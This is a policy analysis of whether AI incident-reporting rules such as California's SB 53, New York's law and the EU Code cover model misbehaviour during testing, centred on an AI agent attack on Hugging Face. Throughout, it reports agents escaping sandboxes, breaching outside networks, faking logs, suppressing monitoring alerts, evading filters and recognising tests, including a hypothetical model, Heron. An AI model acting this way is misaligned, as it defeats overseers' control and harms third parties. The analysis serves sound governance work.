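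OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This suggests that OpenAI thinks the law does not currently cover these models, although the existing duty applies to all of a developer's frontier models, whether released or not.

### SB 1047 and New York's first definition

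Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He told Mission Local there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The attack fits at least two of SB 1047's four categories of reportable incident, because the models did something other than what a user had requested and the technical controls that should have isolated them failed.

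However, SB 1047 also required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed how dangerous its models already were. But the risk of serious harm was higher than before while the agents had administrator-level access to part of a widely used platform. The earlier breakouts may also have made the prototype more dangerous. OpenAI says it trained the prototype's agents while the first message board and the internet access were available, and that the agents later built a new message board by another method. If they learned to do this in training, the events of May increased the risk as well as revealing it.

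Wiener is therefore probably right, though the wording would have given OpenAI a serious counterargument. His "pathways" may also include SB 1047's other duties. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped to prevent such incidents. He could be right even if the attack did not meet the bill's definition of an incident.

New York's 2025 definition fits the attack more easily, because evidence of increased risk was enough. A successful attack on a real company by agents acting on their own is strong evidence of increased risk. Neither text required deception, so it would not have mattered whether the agents faked their logs.

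New York's first definition might also have required a report before the attack. By July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that someone had taken control of an internal server, and they had already linked earlier activity on it to the ExploitGym test. If those facts justified a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, the 72-hour deadline would have been July 8, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have argued that a compromised software server was weak evidence of mass harm, and officials might have done nothing with a report in three days. But of the definitions in the American laws and bills discussed here, this one comes closest to giving officials advance warning.

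### The attack under the EU Code

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so its commitment to report serious incidents applied during testing. The attack caused no known death or injury and no irreversible disruption of infrastructure. It may have harmed Hugging Face's property, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. It may also have infringed data protection law. OpenAI says the agents obtained "limited internal data", and when KQED reported on the case in July, it was still unclear whether that included customer or partner data.

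If none of these harms was serious enough, the Code required a report only if a cyberattack, for which it sets a five-day deadline, counts as a serious incident in itself. The argument that a cyberattack does not count is somewhat stronger, but a cautious signatory would have filed a report.

The AI Act's exemption for testing before release would probably not have covered the whole incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which describes only one of the two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, further testing of it was not testing before release. The unreleased prototype carried out most of the break-in, but OpenAI says agents running on each model took part.

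It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. KQED reports that a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that statement does not name the AI Office. The Code does not require signatories to publish their incident reports, so the lack of a public report does not show whether OpenAI filed one.

The deadlines in the table run from July 20, the day OpenAI linked its models to the attack, and apply only if the incident met the relevant definition.

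| Rule | Report due | In force at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | August 4 | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | July 23 | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| New York's definition of 2025 | July 23 | No, New York repealed it in March 2026 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 23 | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| SB 1047 (California) | July 23 | No, Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
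| Code of Practice (EU), for a cyberattack | July 25 | Yes, for signatories, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2 |

Only California and the EU had rules in force. The California deadline had passed by the time Snow spoke, but new evidence can arguably start a new reporting period. If OpenAI first learned of the log tampering from the independent investigation, and the tampering made the incident reportable, a report was due by September 10 at the latest, 15 days after the findings came out.

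OpenAI's announcement on July 21 came before any of these deadlines, so a confidential report would have added little to what officials could already read online about the attack. A report on the events of May, June and early July would have been more useful, because the company had not made them public.

### Incidents that turn on a single element

Several other incidents from 2026 are easier to classify, because one missing element decides the answer.

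Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency. If the tests simply left a connection open, the models did not subvert a control by using it, so the deception clause would apply only if a model also hid the break-in from Anthropic. Under New York's first definition, the misconfiguration could have counted as a failed control.

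A model can also deceive someone other than its developer. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits suing five AI companies allege that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. ABC News, which the complaint cites, described it as a false tip by an Anthropic model about an unsolved murder. Sending the police false information could do real damage, but it does not deceive Anthropic. California would require a report only if the model also concealed the tip from the company and the remaining elements held, or if a loss of control hurt someone.

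KQED also describes an April test in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from an isolated system and get a message out. The model succeeded, then built a route to the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit an escape rather than deception, and the evaluation exclusion is irrelevant without deception. New York's first definition would have distinguished the escape, which the researcher requested, from the extra step, which the researcher apparently did not request.

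The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with the model's cyber safeguards off. According to a September report in The Next Web, the model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated attacks could not hurt anyone, and an attack outside the task's scope does not in itself deceive the developer. The results are still relevant to the risk element, because OpenAI would need this kind of comparison with an earlier model if Astra deceived the company in another test.

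The exclusion for evaluations does not cover internal use. On July 20 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. If staff were using the model for ordinary work at the time, no evaluation was under way and the exclusion would not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the model had deceived the company and the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Posting to a public website suggests that the model was acting openly.

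OpenAI's October disclosure comes closer to meeting the deception clause. The company reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that suppresses an alert to keep staff from seeing its actions deceives the developer and subverts its monitoring, and the exclusion does not apply to ordinary work. But the clause covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, so the ability alone is not enough. If agents did suppress alerts or disable monitoring, whether the clause applied would depend on what they were hiding and how dangerous it was.

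The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. A training run is probably not an evaluation, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exclusion for evaluations. It might not need to, because getting past a filter subverts a control but is deceptive only if the agent disguised what it was doing, and consulting a chatbot is weak evidence of a risk of mass harm. OpenAI stopped the run anyway, which shows that a company can treat an event as serious without having a duty to report it.

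Under the EU Code, the location of the harm may also matter. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. If the agents seriously damaged the owner's property or their actions led to an infringement of EU data protection law, the incident could be reportable even if they deceived no one. In June, OpenAI agents gained access to an Australian government health statistics portal. Copying Australian records is less likely to infringe EU law, so whether that incident is reportable would depend more on whether a breach is reportable in itself.

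### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".

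That figure is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have.

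The figure is also not a count of unreported critical safety incidents. Unless one of the 80 or so events killed or injured someone, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it as a loss of control. Some might fall under the deception clause, but determining that would require details the state says it does not have. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted communications about "select security incidents".

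The title page of the complaint cites two older laws but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The second is the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither requires the state to prove that a model deceived its developer or that anyone was injured, and neither excludes evaluations. The state can base its case on the testing itself, whereas a claim that OpenAI failed to report would depend on a contested definition.

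Bonta may have chosen these laws because they offered an easier claim, so the choice does not show that he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. The choice does affect the penalties. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while a large developer can owe up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

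OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state, saying it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In response, the state points to the Australian portal. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

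The suit could still help establish what OpenAI knew and when. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, but the company's own report describes staff noticing forbidden internet access in May and a compromised server in early July. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, so those dates would matter if any of the earlier events met the law's definition. The independent investigators had agreed not to look into how OpenAI responded. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account, although that may not happen if the two sides settle first.

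## Whether behaviour in tests should be reportable

People who disagree about whether developers should report misbehaviour in tests often have different events in mind. Suppose Heron does three things during testing:

- Engineers leave a mock log open to editing, and Heron deletes lines from it. This is provoked deception.
- Engineers ask Heron to attack a practice server, and it escapes from the sandbox and searches the developer's own network for the answer. This is unplanned conduct.
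- Heron then copies files from a hospital's network. This affects an outsider who never agreed to take part in a test.

The arguments for exempting tests are fairly strong for the mock log. They are much weaker for the escape, and they hardly apply to the hospital.

### The case for exempting tests

An obvious reason to exempt deception tests is that engineers design them to produce deception. If they give Heron a motive and an opportunity to falsify a log, and it does so, officials may learn little from the report except that the test worked. Anthropic built its blackmail scenario in much the same way.

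But engineers who give a model the opportunity to misbehave don't know how it will respond, which is why they run the test. Car makers also learn from the damage to dummies in crashes they stage. A single provoked deception is rarely significant, but the rate of deception can be, as when OpenAI's o3 model took far fewer covert actions after training.

Reports of provoked deception could also overwhelm the agency that receives them, since a developer may run thousands of staged tests. But Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate their reports. A periodic report could then cover hundreds of deceptions in one entry that describes the test and says how often the model deceived.

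Escapes and break-ins seem to be far rarer. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or evaluations between July and October 2026. The article, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the likely total above 80. Eighty would be five per company per month. The estimate is rough, because companies may have missed some incidents and a security vendor benefits from concern about AI agents. Even if there were three times as many, companies could manage to report each one on a short form.

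A more serious worry is that a duty to report would discourage developers from looking for problems. The developer that searches hardest would find the most problems, file the most reports and attract the most attention. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of this. California's suit against OpenAI already relies partly on what the company told the Attorney General about losing control of its agents.

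Having to report misbehaviour in tests might discourage developers from testing, but they also have reasons to continue. Signatories of the EU Code must assess their models for deception, and a flaw missed in testing may do a company far more harm when customers find it later. Legislators can also make reporting less risky. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena propose combining reporting with minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reports by testing less.

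Supporters of an exemption can also argue that contrived tests are a poor guide to ordinary use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real situations. An official who read that Heron falsifies logs 40% of the time might not realise that it did so only when engineers had warned it about the monitor.

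However, artificial conditions can make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous. Anthropic's concern was partly that short tests miss problems that develop over a longer conversation. A report can also describe how the test was set up, so that officials can judge how far the result applies elsewhere.

A contrived test can have real effects, too. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test from October 2026 in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They probed the site for hidden entry points, tried to make its database run their commands and impersonated Epoch's staff by name.

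The remaining argument is that companies publish their findings anyway. Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts of the incident on the same day, although no regulator required them to. Neely thinks each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish, and compares this to the way insurers improved ship safety before governments regulated it. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

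That pressure exists only when someone else knows about the incident. If Heron deletes lines from a mock log on its developer's own computers, no other party can publish an account. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach there. SB 53's findings, which Cal OES reproduces on its reporting page, state that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" reporting. The legislature was writing about safety reporting in general, but it clearly did not think voluntary publication was enough.

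### The case for requiring reports

The main argument for reporting test behaviour is that officials need to hear about a danger before it hurts anyone. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns nothing from the reports that it would not already know. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's text, give incident reports much the same purpose.

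*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, gives this argument less support because it ties adverse event reporting to the effects of AI after release. This could mean that warnings to officials before release belong in other documents, such as transparency reports. But the report also says that policymakers should learn from adversarial testing as well as from harm that has already happened, and an incident report is one way to get test evidence to them.

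A warning is also useful only if someone can act on it. SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a company to stop a test. Arnold and Llerena accept that reports bring little benefit if they stay with a state agency that has limited authority. They propose that states share reports with governors, legislatures and, for national security risks, the federal government.

Testing is also where the most capable models are likely to misbehave first. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They add that the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up AI research. If so, reporting that begins only after release will increasingly cover models that are no longer the most dangerous.

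A developer could answer that tests exist to find faults before release. If Heron hides commands in March and the engineers fix this in April, no customer uses the March version. This is a good answer for the mock log if the fix worked, but the fix does not help the hospital whose files Heron copied in March. According to TechRadar, about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party.

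Another argument is that developers decide what to call their evaluations. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so a company that labels a hacking test as a deception test may never have to defend the label. Outside evaluators help only partly, because the companies they evaluate also pay them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

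Even if the exclusion were repealed, the developer would still decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a vaguer question than what a test was for. An auditor can compare a dated test plan with the test itself, but has no similar way to check a judgement about the chance of mass deaths. The problem of labels is therefore at least as good a reason for better records and audits as for repeal.

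### What changes when models recognise tests

Some models behave differently when they classify a situation as a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail more than eight times as often when it classified the situation as real as when it classified it as a test. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't prove that the classification caused the lower rate in tests, because the researchers did not assign the classifications at random.

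In the more recent Trajectory incident, agents acted on a similar distinction. Trajectory redirected its agents to a local copy of Epoch's website, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the live site's numerical address and went back to the real site. According to Neely, this happened twice. The incident shows that some agents can tell a copy from the real site and that engineers can't assume a model will stay in the copy, but a single incident can't show how often models recognise tests.

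Models can also mistake a real target for part of a test. TechRadar reports that in some of Anthropic's 2026 tests, the models were told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the machines connected to the internet. A model in that position might attack a real company, thinking it was part of the exercise.

A reporting rule can still distinguish tests from use in cases like these, because the evaluation exclusion depends on the actual setting, regardless of whether the model identifies it as a test.

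Recognition does make test results less reliable. Suppose Heron behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test and deceives at some fixed rate when it does not. The deception rate that engineers measure is then

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate when Heron does not recognise the test.

If Heron behaves honestly in the 80% of tests it recognises and deceives in 20% of the others, the engineers measure a deception rate of 4%. If a later version recognises 95% of tests and still deceives in 20% of the others, the measured rate falls to 1%, although Heron is no more honest. The developer would have fewer deceptions to report, with or without the exclusion, even though its tests had become less informative.

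A model might also recognise a test and deceive because it infers that the exercise calls for deception, which would make the measured rate of deception too high. Whether the rate is too high or too low, officials would need to know how often the model seemed to recognise the test as well as how often it deceived. Neither California's incident form nor its transparency report requires this information.

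### Separate rules for the three kinds of event

The case for an exemption is strongest for deception provoked in a staged environment. Nobody outside the test is at risk, and requiring a report within days of every instance would overwhelm officials. A periodic summary would give them most of the useful information with far less paperwork. A developer should still report quickly if a result reveals a new and serious danger, such as a model that can hide a major cyberattack from every monitor its developer has.

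An escape from a sandbox is different because the engineers did not plan it and a real control failed. It should be reportable even if nobody is hurt and the model accurately records every command it uses to break out. Concealment may make the escape more worrying, but it should not determine whether the escape must be reported to officials.

When a test affects an outsider, its purpose should matter even less. The hospital's files are equally exposed whether Heron was taking a hacking test, taking a deception test or maintaining the company's code. Consent does matter, because if the hospital had agreed to let Heron attack its network, the break-in would be part of the test and the hospital would already know about it. Neely describes Epoch's proposed standards for evaluators, which include informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

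A rule about outsiders would cover some fairly trivial events. Hoefer describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. No category in SB 53 clearly fits, because nobody was hurt and the model apparently hid nothing from Anthropic. One report covering all 20 applications would have taken little effort, and officials would have learned from it that a model might turn to a real system when a practice one fails.

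### Proposals to change the definition

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest that this includes unexpected information, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. By this standard, the first evidence that a very capable model hides its commands would be reportable, but the five-hundredth example probably would not be.

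The weakness of this approach is its vagueness. A developer would have to predict what would surprise officials, and one that already expected the worst of its models might decide that nothing they did was surprising. Arnold and Llerena partly address this by proposing narrow rulemaking powers, so that an agency could specify which events must be reported and remove those it already understands. They also accept stricter conditions for more burdensome disclosures. They wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that also publishes on AI whistleblower law, so they have an interest in shaping policy but not in selling models.

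OpenAI's proposal of August 21, 2026 is narrower and does not clearly involve reporting. The company asked California to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The passage Engadget quotes does not require developers to tell the state what the monitoring finds. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the proposal as going "beyond just reporting", but monitoring would go further than reporting only if developers also had to report the results.

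The wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face but leave out several similar events. The word "and" means that conduct must threaten both security controls and confidential information. If Heron shut down a hospital's server without being able to read anything on it, the developer would not have to monitor for this. The definition would probably also exclude the visa applications, because the model submitted a public form. It does not cover deception that stays inside the developer's network.

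OpenAI has several interests in this proposal. It had recently caused the best-known incident of the kind and was already paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extending such costs to competitors could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Kimura's company specialises in AI control systems and might gain customers from the rule. The Next Web reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the proposal anyway, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

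The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. His company was the victim of such an attack, so it has an obvious interest in prompt warnings. OpenAI's wording did not include the disclosure he asked for.

GovAI's brief, which covers unplanned conduct most directly, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. For sufficiently serious events, it also recommends independent investigations, rules on what data developers must preserve and a duty to plan how to fix the failure. The brief reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. This does not show that the Code required a report, since a cautious company may notify officials of an event that falls short of a serious incident.

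Other industries have long collected reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that cause harm as incidents in its working definition, although it found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The study draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and considers how to combine mandatory reporting thresholds with voluntary reporting channels. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, from the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, compares a possible public registry of AI incidents to the systems used in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

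The comparison with aviation has limits. Two planes that pass too close together are easy to recognise as a near miss because everyone agrees on what a collision is. Judging how close a falsified mock log came to a catastrophe is much harder. A sandbox escape is more like the aviation case, since engineers can establish which boundary the model crossed and what it could then reach.

The US government has adopted a similar definition, but only in voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, applies mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to Hoefer, such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. A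 near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This definition separates the three kinds of event quite well. Heron's escape would be a control incident, even if Heron was open about it and harmed nobody. Deleting lines from a mock log probably would not be, because the log protects nothing. If a red-teamer told Heron to falsify the log, the action would count as instructed. Like New York's first definition, this one focuses on instructions, but the federal agencies do not require evidence of an increased risk of mass harm.

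The word "uninstructed" also leaves a gap. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat actions caused by hidden malicious prompts, or by a deliberately planted flaw in a model, as instructed. If an attacker's prompt made Heron copy the hospital's files, the copying would not be a control incident, although the hospital would be no better off. This distinction is useful for finding out why a model misbehaved, but it is a poor way to decide whether a victim should be told.

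California could not easily adopt the federal definition of a control incident without new legislation. Under the text from CounselStack, Cal OES may accept federal guidance as a substitute only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules or stricter. The federal definition is weaker than SB 53 in one category, because it does not cover a person who steals a model's weights and injures someone with them. Accepting the guidance on its own would therefore be hard to justify.

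### California's November recommendations

Two reports in November 2026 brought the issue back before California's legislature. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the first, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), on November 10. The report's summary calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It presents the handling of incident reports as a design choice for the state and does not offer a new definition.

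Several contributors have relevant experience but also a stake in the law. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 expert report on which SB 53 was based. One of his co-authors now works at Cal OES, which receives incident reports, and another works at Anthropic, which has to file them. A member of the advisory group has since joined OpenAI.

The second report came from California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted Cal OES and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the report on November 18, including a recommendation to "expand safety incident reporting". The state would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The shutdown power would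 partly answer the objection that officials can do nothing with an early warning.

Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would make any loss of control reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt. Heron's escape would then probably be reportable, as would a resulting break-in at a hospital. On this description, provoked deception inside a sandbox would still not be reportable, because the engineers never lose control. Wiblin campaigns for the plan and mainly wants it to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Newsom has interests of his own. CalMatters notes that he is widely expected to run for president, and his announcement contrasts the plan with President Trump's approach.

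If harm were no longer required, the meaning of "loss of control" would matter far more, because a developer would have to interpret the phrase every time an agent ignored an instruction. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, warned that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. It also pointed out that a federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

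The table compares how the current law and the main proposals would treat the three kinds of event.

| Rule or proposal | Provoked deception | Unplanned conduct in a test | Effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 now | Exempt | Reportable without harm only if the model deceives its developer and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Usually reportable only after death or injury |
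| Arnold and Llerena | Reportable if it changes the understanding of risk | Reportable if unexpected or if it shows a safety failure | Same test |
| OpenAI | Not addressed | Monitoring for possible breaches of third parties | Monitoring, with no reporting duty in the quoted text |
| GovAI | Not singled out | Reportable, including near misses | Reportable |
| NIST, NSA and CISA (voluntary) | Usually not a control incident | Control incident if significant and uninstructed | Control incident if the action was uninstructed |
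| California's recommendations, as Wiblin describes them | Apparently unchanged | Reportable if it is a loss of control | Reportable if it follows from a loss of control |

The proposals also differ on reporting deadlines. California's plan would cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including the Hugging Face attack, could be reported later, because only the most severe need a rapid law enforcement response. Whether 48 hours is reasonable depends on what triggers the report. Engineers can confirm within two days that Heron connected to a hospital's network, but they may need weeks to establish that it deceived them. A short deadline therefore suits a rule about escapes better than it suits the current deception clause.

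A shorter deadline also does nothing about incidents a company has not noticed. A two-day deadline that started at discovery would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI's proposal addresses this delay because monitoring helps a company notice what its models have done, while California's plan addresses the delay between noticing and reporting. A legislature would need both to address both delays.

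None of these proposals has changed SB 53 yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, 2026. According to Wiblin, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed parts of the plan, including incident reporting. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house approved it as an urgency measure or the governor called a special session. New York and Illinois would keep the evaluation exclusion until they amended their own laws.
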